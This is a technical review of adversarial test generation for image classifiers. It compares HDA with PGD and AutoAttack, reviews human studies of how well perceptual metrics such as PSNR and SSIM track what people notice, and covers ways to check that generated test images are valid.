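In the runs Huang and colleagues plotted, the best candidate became adversarial in fewer than 200 iterations. The loss and the quality score then settled at a balance that depended on α.

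### Comparing the three metrics

Huang and colleagues ran experiments on the five datasets listed earlier, using a different type of network for each. They trained ten networks per dataset from different random starting weights. Average test accuracy ranged from 88.3% on CIFAR-10 to 98.7% on MNIST. The search used a population of 1,000, up to 500 iterations and α = 1.

The table extends the previous section's FID figures for CIFAR-10 to all five datasets.

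| Dataset | Loss only | With MSE | With PSNR | With SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.19 | 0.667 | 0.668 | 0.875 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.74 | 0.138 | 0.131 | 0.679 |
| SVHN | 120.2 | 105.4 | 104.1 | 111.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.4 | 65.7 | 67.4 | 76.3 |
| CelebA | 85.7 | 66.0 | 66.6 | 71.9 |

Using any of the metrics gave better results than using the loss alone, but the gain varied widely. MSE lowered the FID by 95% on Fashion-MNIST, 32% on CIFAR-10 and 12% on SVHN.

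The difference between MSE and PSNR came closest to statistical significance on Fashion-MNIST, where PSNR was slightly better (p = 0.056). Huang and colleagues treat a p-value above 0.05 as showing that two methods are equal, which is too strong a conclusion from ten networks. The results do suggest that any difference between MSE and PSNR is small compared with the benefit of using either. The researchers chose MSE for the rest of their experiments.

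The comparison relied on FID and included no human ratings of the images. The paper shows some examples in which the changes are hard to see, but they are only a selection. FID is zero when every image is identical to its seed, so smaller perturbations tend to score better, as they do with MSE. A low score therefore confirms that the search stayed close to the seeds in the features FID compares, but it is weaker evidence that the images look natural.

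For the two greyscale datasets, Huang and colleagues computed FID from the features of their autoencoder instead of Inception-v3, so the scores are not comparable with those for colour images. They also criticise rival methods, arguing that generative models of this kind easily filter out changes to individual pixels. By the same argument, FID computed from autoencoder features could miss faint noise, so the large improvement on Fashion-MNIST deserves some caution.

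### HDA against PGD on the same seeds

Huang and colleagues ran PGD and the MSE version of the genetic search on random and selected seeds. PGD took 10 steps of 2 levels each within the same norm ball. The next table gives the averages for 100 selected seeds, with PGD's figure first in each cell.

| Dataset | Seeds with an adversarial example | Prediction loss | FID | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
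| MNIST | 78.5% / 67.6% | 10.2 / 1.6 | 0.696 / 0.042 | 0.03 / 204 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100% / 100% | 36.1 / 10.0 | 1.351 / 0.016 | 0.04 / 62 |
| SVHN | 98.9% / 98.9% | 9.4 / 3.9 | 103.3 / 91.1 | 9.5 / 238 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% / 100% | 44.8 / 33.4 | 98.6 / 65.8 | 9.7 / 709 |
| CelebA | 100% / 100% | 52.1 / 20.7 | 83.7 / 55.5 | 9.5 / 305 |

The genetic search produced a lower FID on every dataset, but its examples fooled the classifier less strongly. It also took about 73 times as long as PGD on CIFAR-10 and thousands of times as long on MNIST. A population of 1,000 over 500 iterations can require half a million classifier evaluations for one seed, while PGD needs 10 gradient calculations. If the times are per seed, running 100 CIFAR-10 seeds one after another would take nearly 20 hours on the A100 GPU that Huang and colleagues used.

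Running both methods on both sets of seeds separates the effect of the search from that of the seeds. On CIFAR-10, switching from random to selected seeds raised the FID slightly, from 96.1 to 98.6 for PGD and from 62.6 to 65.8 for the genetic search. The genetic search's lower FID therefore came from the search. Selecting seeds mattered more for finding failures. On MNIST, it raised the genetic search's success rate from 20.8% to 67.6% and PGD's from 42.2% to 78.5%.

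On MNIST, PGD found more adversarial examples than the genetic search did, even though it could not reach the edge of the ball. PGD started from the seed and took ten steps of 2 levels, so it could change a pixel value by at most 20 levels, or 0.078 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the ball's radius was 0.1.

The FID comparison also favours HDA, because PGD maximises the loss without minimising the distance from the seed. A gradient-based attack that minimises distance, such as the adaptive method of Rony and colleagues, would be a stronger baseline. So would PGD followed by shrinking each perturbation until its loss matched that of the genetic search. The comparison supports using HDA when gradients are unavailable, but with white-box access, one of these methods might give equally close images with less computation.

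Huang and colleagues define the loss as a difference between probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, but the losses in the table are far above 1. They probably computed the losses from the network's raw scores. Their setting of α = 1 is therefore a poor guide for a tester who uses probabilities or scales the metric differently.

They also compared HDA with coverage-guided testing, which generates images that activate as many parts of the network as possible. Coverage-guided testing found adversarial examples for only 44.9% of the selected CIFAR-10 seeds, with an FID of 90.5, and took about 1,800 seconds. HDA's advantage is clearer here, since coverage-guided testing was worse on all three measures.

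### HDA against AutoAttack on networks trained to resist attack

HDA's most striking results are on networks that Huang and colleagues had trained on PGD's adversarial examples to make them harder to fool. In the table, a method's success rate is the share of seeds for which it found an adversarial example. The last three columns show the average density of the seeds' features.

| Dataset | PGD success | AutoAttack success | HDA success | Density, PGD | Density, HDA | Density, random seeds |
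|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.4% | 4.9% | 36.8% | 0.0038 | 0.0214 | 0.0034 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 20.1% | 26.8% | 90.3% | 0.0032 | 0.0118 | 0.0033 |
| SVHN | 50.7% | 50.5% | 96.0% | 0.0034 | 0.0154 | 0.0032 |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.5% | 41.9% | 86.5% | 0.0028 | 0.0261 | 0.0033 |
| CelebA | 37.2% | 40.5% | 96.8% | 0.0032 | 0.0103 | 0.0034 |

HDA, a black-box search, found about twice as many failures on CIFAR-10 as AutoAttack, an ensemble of strong attacks, in a ball of the same size. This is apparently because HDA searched around seeds chosen for their fragility, while the other attacks had to use random ones. The densities suggest this, since PGD's and AutoAttack's match those of random seeds and HDA's are several times higher.

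The results for normally trained networks in the same experiment support this. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, PGD's success rates and FIDs match its random-seed results from the earlier comparison, while HDA's match its selected-seed results. When both methods had the same seeds in that comparison, HDA never found significantly more adversarial examples than PGD, so its higher success rate on the resistant networks cannot be attributed to the quality metric. Much of it may come from the seeds.

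The difference in image quality is more likely to be real. On the resistant CIFAR-10 networks, the FID was 62.8 for HDA and 113.1 for PGD, a gap of about 50 points, whereas changing the seeds had shifted the FID by only 2 or 3 points on the normally trained networks. On MNIST, however, HDA's FID of 0.029 was not significantly different from the 0.035 of AutoAttack, which has no quality term.

Some of the reported figures also appear to be wrong. On the resistant CIFAR-10 networks, the fast gradient sign method and PGD have identical success rates and FIDs, including the spread across networks, and the same is true on the normally trained CelebA networks. Two different attacks are unlikely to match so exactly. A fair rerun would give every attack the same seeds and report results for random and selected seeds separately.

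### Test generators since HDA

Huang and colleagues published the journal version of their paper in 2024. Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025) cite HDA in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* but did not test it. They compared four other tools on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They measured naturalness with LPIPS, a distance computed from a trained network's features, because they think simple distance-based metrics capture human perception poorly.

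SINVAD is a tool that searches through the compressed features of an autoencoder, and Mzoughi and colleagues could not adapt that autoencoder to ImageNet's larger and more varied images. HDA uses its autoencoder only to choose seeds, which is less demanding because it doesn't have to generate realistic images. Still, the largest images in the HDA experiments were 64 pixels square, so HDA's density estimates have not been tested on full-size photographs.

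Other recent tools replace pixel changes with image generators. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) uses a diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise. Dan, Admodisastro and colleagues (2026), in *AdapFuzzer*, train a generator to produce perturbations and choose seeds for variety instead of density. Their tool samples 20 candidate seeds at a time, adds the one least like any seed already in the queue, and repeats until the queue holds 100. This covers unusual pictures that HDA's ranking would skip, but uses more of the budget on inputs that may be rare in practice.

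AdapFuzzer's generator also balances fooling the classifier against realism and small perturbations, using weights that change during the run. According to the paper's text, the emphasis shifts towards misclassification when too few images fool the classifier, but in its pseudocode the weight on small perturbations increases instead, which would normally make success even rarer. HDA's rule of leaving out the quality term until most candidates are adversarial is easier to follow and check.

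On a CIFAR-10 network, AdapFuzzer generated an average of 742 adversarial examples, compared with 365 for the next best tool. On one ImageNet network, it generated about 20, while the fast gradient sign method generated 211. Dan and colleagues report no image-quality scores, so we can't tell whether the generator's examples are any closer to natural images than those from HDA's pixel search.

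## How well the metrics agree with human observers

Researchers have asked people whether they can see the change in an altered image, how much it annoys them, and which label they would give the picture. A change that affects one answer may not affect another. Faint grain in a clear sky may be visible without bothering anyone, and heavy grain on a photograph of a truck is annoying, but people can still label it a truck.

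For a tester, it matters most that the image keeps its true label, because otherwise it is not an adversarial example. Visible or annoying distortion is useful mainly as a rough warning that the image is unrealistic. None of the studies described here asked people whether a camera could have taken the picture.

### Whether the label survives

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter recruited 399 people online for *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (2018) and asked each to label 25 small pictures from ten options. One group saw unaltered images, another saw ordinary adversarial examples, and a third saw images at a similar distance from the originals but designed to mislead people as well as the network. No participant saw both an original and its altered version, so none could infer a label from the original.

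The researchers ran this test with three measures of distance. The last three columns show how often people chose the original label.

| Distance from the seed | Dataset | Unaltered | Ordinary adversarial examples | Designed to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 5% of pixels changed | MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| Perturbation length of 6 | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| Largest change of 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

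For the digits, a member of the team changed about 35 of the 784 pixels by hand in a photo editor until the picture showed a different number.

The middle row is a direct test of MSE and PSNR. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a perturbation of length 6 over 3,072 values gives:

MSE = 6² / 3,072 ≈ 0.0117, so PSNR ≈ 19.3 dB

All the altered images in that row had these scores, yet people recognised 89% of one group and 57% of the other, which had a different SSIM. The researchers started the search from a high-SSIM image for the ordinary examples and from a low-SSIM image for the misleading ones. In the last row, they raised or lowered SSIM after each step of PGD. SSIM therefore gave information about the label that MSE and PSNR could not.

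These perturbations were much larger than usual. A change of 0.1 is about 25 levels, whereas the usual CIFAR-10 ball has a radius of 8 levels, and every image in it has a PSNR of at least 30.1 dB. Sharif and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to fool people at lower limits. The experiment is a reason to be cautious about loose limits on MSE, but it is not evidence that labels often change inside the usual ball.

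A high SSIM does not guarantee that two images have the same label. Sharif and colleagues found an SSIM of 0.89 between pictures of two different animals and 0.95 between two portraits showing different people's faces. Adding uniform noise to the same originals gave 0.77 and 0.87. A minimum SSIM of 0.88 would have accepted both pairs with different subjects and rejected both noisy pictures. An adversarial search that also keeps the perturbation within a small norm ball could hardly replace one face with another.

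### When a change becomes visible

People notice changes to a normal-sized photograph long before they would give it a different label. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, therefore measured the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change that an observer detects. If a metric D matched human sight, it would give the same value to every version of a photograph that is only just noticeably different:

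D(x, x₁) = D(x, x₂) whenever x₁ and x₂ are both just noticeably different from x

A researcher can run this test without knowing the threshold in advance by changing the photograph in several ways, finding the point at which people notice each change, and comparing the metric's values at those points.

Sen and colleagues changed photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 pixels square, in ten directions. Two directions came from the fast gradient sign method and PGD. The other eight moved pixel values towards the middle of the range in simple patterns, such as a central rectangle, scattered dots or the area around an eye. Participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen the change one step at a time, could go back to compare, and submitted the image when they first saw a difference.

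Sixty-eight people recruited online each completed 34 trials. In four of these, the picture suddenly became very noisy at step 20. The researchers kept only the data from the 42 people who stopped between steps 18 and 22 in all four.

The table shows the median result for some pairs of changes. The PSNR values follow from the perturbation lengths that the paper reports.

| Photograph | Measure at the just-noticeable point | One change | Another change |
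|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw | PSNR | PGD's perturbation: 42.0 dB | All values moved towards mid-grey: 29.5 dB |
| Cat | Levels per changed value | 288 scattered red values: 62 | 288 red values around the eyes: 37 |
| Cat | Levels per changed value | 8×12 rectangle: 35 | 101×101 rectangle: 12 |
| Panda | Levels per changed value | 101×101 rectangle: 6 | Whole image: 9.5 |

The macaw result is a problem for using a single PSNR threshold. People noticed PGD's fine pattern when a typical pixel had changed by 2 levels, but they noticed the overall loss of contrast only at 8.5 levels. A threshold of 36 dB would therefore accept some images in which the PGD pattern is visible and reject some in which people can't see the loss of contrast.

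The second row shows that no pixel norm matches human observers, including the norms behind MSE and the norm ball. Both changes altered 288 values by equal amounts, so any norm gives them the same distance when the number of levels is the same. People still noticed the change around the eyes much sooner (p = 9.5 × 10⁻⁶). In the panda photograph, they noticed the rectangle before the larger change to the whole image, perhaps because the rectangle's border stood out against the black and white fur.

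SSIM also failed the test. For the panda, its values at the just-noticeable point differed between the whole-image change and the fast gradient sign method (p = 1.1 × 10⁻⁹), as did distances between the features of Inception-v3, the network behind FID. For the macaw, the median feature distance was 13.6 for PGD's perturbation and 1.8 for scattered red dots, although both were only just noticeable. A large shift in Inception-v3's features is expected because PGD had attacked that network, but the result suggests caution about using FID when Inception-v3 is the classifier under test.

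Since no measure passed, Sen and colleagues asked which came closest. They divided each measure by its value between the photograph and a black image, then looked for the smallest spread across people and directions. The 3-norm varied least:

‖δ‖₃ = (Σ |δᵢ|³)^(1/3)

Cubing the changes gives large ones more weight than squaring them does. The ranking is less reliable because the spread depends on how the measure is written. For example, MSE and the 2-norm always rank images the same way, but using MSE squares the ratios in this comparison, which shrinks their spread because they are well below 1. The result is some evidence about which norm to choose, but a poor basis for comparing norms with SSIM. It also leaves out the trials in which people gave up without noticing anything, which were common when only one value changed.

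Three photographs are too few to set a general threshold, and the participants could always look back at the original, which a person who receives a single image cannot do. Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal (2021) tested that situation in *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*. For each attack, 110 online workers judged a total of 100 faces as altered, unaltered or impossible to tell, after seeing one example of a heavily altered face. The researchers took the majority answer for each face and compared the results with the length of the perturbation and with DSSIM, a dissimilarity score based on SSIM that is lower when images are more alike.

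| Attack | DSSIM | Average perturbation length | Faces judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 0.033 | 6.7 | 54% |
| Square | 0.033 | 8.5 | 71% |
| NES | 0.062 | 9.1 | 82% |
| Square | 0.052 | 11.6 | 95% |

Workers' accuracy differed by 17 percentage points between two attacks with the same DSSIM, and the faces with the worst DSSIM were not the easiest to spot. Perturbation length ranks these four cases correctly, but not all the others. At a length of 10.0, for example, workers judged only 60% of the Square attack's faces correctly. With 100 faces per result, chance can move a figure by several points.

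Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues conclude that neither metric captures visibility, because neither has a linear relation to the detection rate. But a tester doesn't need a linear relation, since a threshold works as long as the metric ranks images in the right order. They also found that the two metrics rose almost together, so reporting both adds little. Bright faces with large areas of skin were the easiest to spot, which is consistent with the idea that noise shows most in smooth regions.

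Attacks with the same norm ball also vary widely in visibility. In a test from *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten people each saw 40 altered images, ten from each of four attacks with a radius of 16 levels. The researchers told them that half the images were altered and asked them to pick the 20 most altered. People picked 84% of one attack's images, 54% of another's and about 30% from each of the remaining two. Because everyone had to pick 20, these percentages rank the attacks but do not show how many images looked altered.

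*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports a test in which 26 volunteers compared pairs of face images and said which one was altered or that both were the same. They identified the altered image in 35% of trials at a radius of 4 levels, 60.8% at 8 and 88.3% at 16. The result at 4 levels could be chance, because a person guessing evenly among the three answers would be right a third of the time. But people who see no difference will probably answer "the same", in which case the 35% reflects real detection, and the test was not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

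People may well see a perturbation of 8 levels, the usual CIFAR-10 radius, in a larger photograph. *RAID* (2025), a dataset of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports an average SSIM of 0.85 at 8 levels, 0.63 at 16 and 0.47 at 32. *RAID* declines to call any of these perturbations imperceptible, because it measured only distances and did not test visibility.

### How annoying the change is

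In most studies of image quality, observers rate how bad a change looks, and researchers compare the average ratings with a metric's scores. They usually summarize the agreement with the rank correlation, which is 1 when the ratings and scores put all the images in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) applied six attacks at five strengths to 12 ImageNet photographs, producing 360 images. In a laboratory, 18 observers saw each original photograph beside its altered version and rated the change from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible).

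Liu, Zhou and colleagues ran a much larger study, *Stealthiness Assessment of Adversarial Perturbation*, which an IEEE journal accepted in 2024. They applied 12 attacks to 400 photographs and kept the 10,586 images that fooled Inception-v3. Four groups of 15 observers took part, and each group rated the images made from 100 of the photographs.

Observers first looked at the seed and the altered image side by side for five seconds. If they saw a difference, they rated how annoying it was on a scale from 0 to just under 80. If they saw none, they opened a greyscale map of the pixel differences and magnified it 5, 10, 15 and then 20 times. This second step gave scores from 80 to 100, with lower scores for perturbations that appeared earlier and 100 for those that never appeared.

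The table gives the strength of each metric's rank correlation with the observers' average scores. MAD (most apparent distortion) is a more elaborate formula based on features of human vision. LIVE is a standard collection of 779 images with ordinary distortions such as blur and compression.

| Metric | Fezza and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | LIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.958 | 0.885 | 0.873 |
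| Perturbation length (L2) | 0.958 | 0.885 | – |
| SSIM | 0.939 | 0.827 | 0.948 |
| MAD | 0.973 | 0.868 | 0.967 |
| Largest change (L∞) | 0.645 | 0.657 | – |

Fezza and colleagues conclude that pixel norms are unsuitable and that image-quality metrics should replace them. Their figures support this for the L∞ norm, but not for the L2 norm, which is the length of the perturbation. The L2 norm and PSNR always rank images of the same size in the same order, so their rank correlations with human ratings are identical, and higher than SSIM's.

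The correlations in this study are high partly because the attacks ranged from invisible to very annoying, and almost any measure of strength can tell those extremes apart. A search inside a small norm ball produces candidates that are much more alike, and the study does not show how well PSNR or SSIM would rank them.

SSIM agrees with human observers better than PSNR does on LIVE, but worse on both sets of adversarial images. This is probably due in large part to how the images were changed. Blur and compression remove detail, and they can look much worse than a brightness shift with the same MSE, as in the equal-MSE pictures of boats described earlier. Most adversarial perturbations instead add a fine pattern. When two images have similar patterns, they differ mainly in the strength of the noise, which MSE measures.

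The rating scale used by Liu and colleagues may also favour PSNR. A magnified difference map shows the perturbation by itself, so texture in the photograph cannot hide it. SSIM penalises noise less in textured areas, which suits someone looking at the photograph but not someone looking at the map. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Fezza and colleagues used no such maps and PSNR still did slightly better than SSIM.

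On PIPAL, a collection that includes the output of image-restoration programs, the correlations with human judgments were 0.255 for PSNR and 0.340 for SSIM. A metric's good agreement with observers on one kind of change is therefore weak evidence that it will agree with them on another. Even complex wavelet SSIM, the variant that tolerates small shifts, had a correlation of only 0.615 on the adversarial images.

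The observers' scores also have weaknesses. Liu and colleagues treated a score as an outlier if it fell outside the 95% confidence interval of the average. With 15 observers, that interval extends only about half a standard deviation (1.96 / √15) on each side of the average. If the scores followed a bell curve, this rule would discard about 60% of them. The averages may hardly change, but they are based on far fewer scores than the design suggests. Each observer also had to rate roughly 2,600 images, and most observers already knew something about adversarial attacks.

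### Scores from a trained model

Liu and colleagues give an example in which the worse-looking image has the higher PSNR. They compared two altered versions of a photograph, one made with the fast gradient sign method (PSNR 28.35 dB) and one made with an attack that slightly displaces pixels (27.36 dB). Observers scored the first 0.33 out of 1 and the second 0.58. Displacing the pixels changed many values, but the result was less annoying than the noise in the first image.

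To improve on these metrics, Liu and colleagues trained a scoring model on their dataset. It uses two existing networks to extract features from the seed and the altered image, then compares the features. It scores each region and averages the scores, giving more weight to regions where the change is strong or the picture's content is important. On held-out photographs, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.978 with the observers' scores. For the example above, it gave 0.32 and 0.55.

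The comparison with PSNR and SSIM is uneven because those formulas were not trained on the dataset. Liu and colleagues retrained six other learned metrics on it, and these scored between 0.942 and 0.972. One of them rose from 0.457 to 0.972 with retraining. The held-out photographs were new to the models, but the same attacks and settings had appeared in training, so a model could learn what each attack's pattern looks like and how people tend to rate it.

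The model lost its advantage when Liu and colleagues trained it on TID2013, a standard set of ordinary distortions. It then scored 0.875 on the adversarial images, slightly below PSNR. Someone testing a new attack might therefore gain little by using the model instead of PSNR, which is a one-line formula.

The model's score is also easy to inflate. Liu and colleagues took already perturbed images and changed each pixel value by at most another 0.005, about 1 level, in the direction that raised the predicted score. The score rose by 0.09 to 0.20 on average, depending on the strength of the original perturbation. One grade of annoyance, such as the step from "annoying" to "slightly annoying", covers 0.20. Liu and colleagues therefore restrict the model to scoring finished images and recommend traditional metrics for the search.

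Traditional metrics can also have this problem. When Quan and colleagues used SSIM as the only quality measure in an attack, the images had visible, unwanted textures and a poor PSNR. The correlation studies used images from attacks that mostly did not use SSIM. A search that maximises a metric can find images that score better than they look. PSNR's correlation of 0.885 may therefore overstate how well it ranks images optimised for it.

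People can rank candidate images by similarity themselves, which removes the need for a formula. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019) ran an evolutionary search in which a person picked the candidates that looked closest to the seed image, and these shaped the next generation. In the shortest version, the person chose five images out of at most 20, three times. The method is practical only for a few important seed images.

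To measure how much people agree with one another, the study also had twenty observers each pick the five closest images for each of ten seeds. On average, an observer's five picks differed from the group's by 0.73 images, while a ranking by total absolute pixel change differed by 1.18. People agreed with each other more than with the ranking, but the ranking still matched most of their picks.

### Setting a threshold with a small viewing test

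The point at which people notice a change depends on the photograph, the attack and the screen, so no published threshold is safe to copy. A tester can find a suitable threshold by showing a sample of the system's own images to about ten people.

The test images should come from the search the tester plans to use, with the same quality metric in its objective, because random noise at the same PSNR would look different. For a radius of 8 levels, the tester could save versions of each seed image at about 43, 40, 37, 34 and 31 dB. The seeds should include smooth, textured, bright and dark images.

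The label test comes first, while the pictures are still new to the observers. Each person sees each seed in only one version, altered or unaltered, and chooses a label from the full list. A good example is the test in *LAION-C* (2025), a collection of heavily distorted images, where 19 people saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose one of 16 classes. With 150 seeds, ten people and six versions (five altered and one unaltered), the tester gets 250 labels per version. The tester needs the labels for unaltered seeds because people make mistakes on those too.

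To test whether a change is visible, the tester shows a seed and its altered version side by side, in random positions, and asks which one is altered. It is better not to offer "both look the same" as an answer. In *IAP* (2025), a study of attacks confined to a small patch, 28 people could also answer that both images looked clean, and they picked out the altered image in only 4.2% of pairs. Guessing between the two images would have given about 50%. People were rarely confident enough to pick the altered image, but a forced choice might have shown that some had a faint suspicion.

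With two answers, the arithmetic is simple. If a share s of observers sees the change and the rest guess, the proportion of correct answers is:

correct = s + (1 − s) / 2

At 75% correct, half the observers see the change, so this is a natural definition of the visibility threshold. Using 24 seeds at five levels gives 120 pairs, which take 16 minutes at eight seconds each. This fits within the 20-minute sessions that Fezza and colleagues and Liu and colleagues used to avoid tiring their observers. A few pairs with an obvious change, like the sudden noise in the study by Sen and colleagues, will identify inattentive observers.

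The screen and viewing distance should stay the same throughout. Tiny images should be enlarged by repeating each pixel, because smoothing would hide noise.

Suppose the two tests give these invented results:

| Version | Correct choice of the altered image | Original label |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | – | 97% |
| 43 dB | 52% | 97% |
| 40 dB | 59% | 97% |
| 37 dB | 70% | 96% |
| 34 dB | 84% | 96% |
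| 31 dB | 94% | 90% |

The 75% point lies between 37 and 34 dB. Linear interpolation gives 37 − 3 × (5 / 14), or about 35.9 dB. Ten people and 24 seeds give 240 answers per level, so the percentage is uncertain by about 5 or 6 points and the threshold by more than 1 dB. The real uncertainty is larger because answers from the same person or about the same seed tend to be alike.

Observers' labeling accuracy stays steady as PSNR falls to 34 dB, then drops. A tester who only needs observers to give the true label could accept images down to 34 dB, while one who also wants half the observers to notice no change would need about 36 dB.

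Testers who want to allow harmless visible changes can also ask people to rate how annoying the changes are. In *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026), participants saw each image for 2 seconds and then rated its artifacts from 1 to 5. A quarter of the 100 images were unaltered originals, whose ratings provide a baseline because ordinary photographs also contain blur and compression marks.

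The same answers can help the tester choose between metrics. The tester computes PSNR and SSIM for every pair and finds the 75% point separately for smooth and textured seeds. If the PSNR thresholds are 40 and 33 dB but the SSIM thresholds are 0.95 and 0.94, SSIM is the better choice for these images because one threshold nearly fits both kinds of seed. Sen and colleagues used the same logic. If neither metric gives similar thresholds, the tester can set a separate threshold for each kind of seed.

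Finally, the tester should try the threshold on new seeds. If observers give the original label to all of 60 images chosen at random from those that pass, the tester can be about 95% confident that observers would label fewer than 5% of passing images differently. The tester should repeat this test for a new attack or a different metric in the objective.

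## Checking the examples found and retraining on them

Some images that a search returns are not real failures. The misclassification may disappear when the tester saves the image and its pixel values are rounded, or a person may agree with the classifier's answer. It makes sense to check the effect of rounding first, because this takes almost no time and removes images that people would otherwise have to label.

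### Rounding to real pixel values

Most searches work with decimal pixel values, while image files and cameras use whole levels from 0 to 255. Suppose a search raises a pixel from level 132, which is 0.5176 on a scale from 0 to 1, to 0.5183. The new value is level 132.17, so rounding returns the pixel to 132. If every value moved by 0.4 levels, the PSNR would be an excellent 56 dB, but rounding would restore the seed exactly.

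Examples that only just cross the decision boundary are the most likely to fail this check. Attacks that minimise distance produce many of them, as do searches with a strong quality term.

Rounding can also take an image out of its norm ball. A radius of 0.03 is 7.65 levels, so a change of the full radius rounds to 8. The tester can prevent this by limiting changes to 7 levels. The tester should then save the image in a lossless format, load it through the software the real system uses, and compute the prediction loss J again. Only images with J still above zero go on to the next check.

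### Confirming the true label

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, asked 220 people to label images from five test generators. Two people saw each image and could also answer that it showed no digit or house number. The researchers called an image valid if both people gave it some label from the list, and then checked whether that label matched the seed's.

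| Tool | What it changes | MNIST: valid | MNIST: label kept | SVHN: valid | SVHN: label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz | adds faint noise to pixels | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| DeepXplore | changes lighting or covers patches | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
| Sinvad | an autoencoder's compressed features | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | inner layers of an image generator | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% |
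| DeepJanus | a line drawing of the digit | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% |

The "label kept" columns cover only the valid images. Sinvad's house numbers looked like house numbers, but 91% of the valid ones now showed a different digit. When the classifier read the new digit correctly, the tool wrongly counted a failure.

DLFuzz's result on SVHN is harder to interpret. Faint noise should rarely turn one digit into another, but these pictures are small and blurred, and some include parts of neighbouring digits. Riccio and Tonella give no comparable figure for unaltered house numbers, so people may have misread many of the seeds too. All the seeds were fives (or pizzas, for ImageNet), and other classes may behave differently.

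The percentages leave out images on which the two people disagreed, about a quarter to a third of the SVHN images. A tester should count these separately and keep them out of the retraining set, because an image that two careful people label differently has no clear true label.

### Whether the image resembles the data

People can label an image that no camera would produce. Riccio and Tonella give the example of an edited image of a dog that is recognisable but looks extremely unrealistic. Automatic validity checks therefore compare the image with the training data.

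Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, use a variational autoencoder for this. Instead of exact pixel values, the half that rebuilds the image (the decoder) predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every pixel. The reconstruction probability measures how well the actual pixels fit the prediction:

log p(x) = Σ log N(xᵢ; μᵢ, σᵢ)

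N is the bell curve with that mean and standard deviation. Suppose the decoder predicts a background pixel with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05. An actual value of 0.12 has 92% of the curve's peak density, while a value of 0.30 has only 0.03%. An autoencoder trained on digits predicts digits well and most other pictures badly, so a low total suggests that the image is unlike the training data.

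The score needs a threshold, and Dola and colleagues set it using a second dataset to represent invalid images. They used pictures of clothing for MNIST and CIFAR-10 for SVHN. They tried many thresholds and kept the one with the highest F-measure, which balances rejecting valid images against accepting invalid ones. The MNIST threshold rejected 0.3% of real digits and accepted 1.4% of the clothing pictures. For SVHN, the figures were 2.4% and 6.2%.

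These low error rates apply to telling digits from shirts, or house numbers from animals and vehicles. A tester needs to tell a natural digit from a slightly speckled one, which is harder. A threshold chosen for the easier task may be wrong for this one.

On average, this check found 42% of the tests from three existing generators invalid. The figure also depends on the model used for the check. The autoencoder rejected from under 1% to 46% of DLFuzz's tests, depending on which of four MNIST classifiers was being tested. Dola and colleagues repeated the check with PixelCNN++, a network that computes an image's probability directly, and it rejected all of these DLFuzz tests.

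Riccio and Tonella compared the results of this check and a similar one, SelfOracle, with the judgements of their human assessors. SelfOracle needs no second dataset. The tester chooses what share of ordinary images it may wrongly reject (0.01% in this study), and SelfOracle sets the threshold using a curve fitted to the reconstruction errors of the training images. Of 99 MNIST images from DLFuzz that people recognised, SelfOracle accepted all of them and the check from Dola and colleagues accepted 40. Training digits have a perfectly black background, so a little noise there can make an autoencoder treat an image as unlike its training data.

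The two checks agreed with people 78% of the time on average, which Riccio and Tonella describe as a good match. However, people accepted most of the images, and the reported counts imply that a rule accepting every image would have agreed with them about 88% of the time, averaged the same way. On the MNIST images from DeepXplore, both checks accepted all 18 that people rejected and rejected most of the 75 that people accepted. Some of the 18 were probably almost entirely white or black, since DeepXplore's lighting change produced such images, and plain images are easy to reconstruct. On ImageNet, both checks accepted everything, including images in which people saw no real object, because the autoencoders had learned enough edges and textures to rebuild nearly any picture.

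Later work gives little reason to rely on reconstruction error alone. In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly 13 image scores correlated with human judgments of validity. They used one dataset of power-grid equipment photographs with artificial rain, fog or snow, and another of CIFAR-10 images with changes such as frost, altered contrast and JPEG compression.

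| Score | Power-grid photographs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| MSE | −0.23 | 0.04 |
| PSNR | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| SSIM | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| Autoencoder reconstruction error | 0.02 | −0.09 |
| Similarity of a trained network's features | 0.78 | 0.01 |

The scores that worked for the large photographs were almost useless for the small ones. MSE and PSNR rank images identically, but they differ in the first column because this correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line. The changes were also much larger than those in a small norm ball, so the table is better evidence about weather effects than about faint perturbations.

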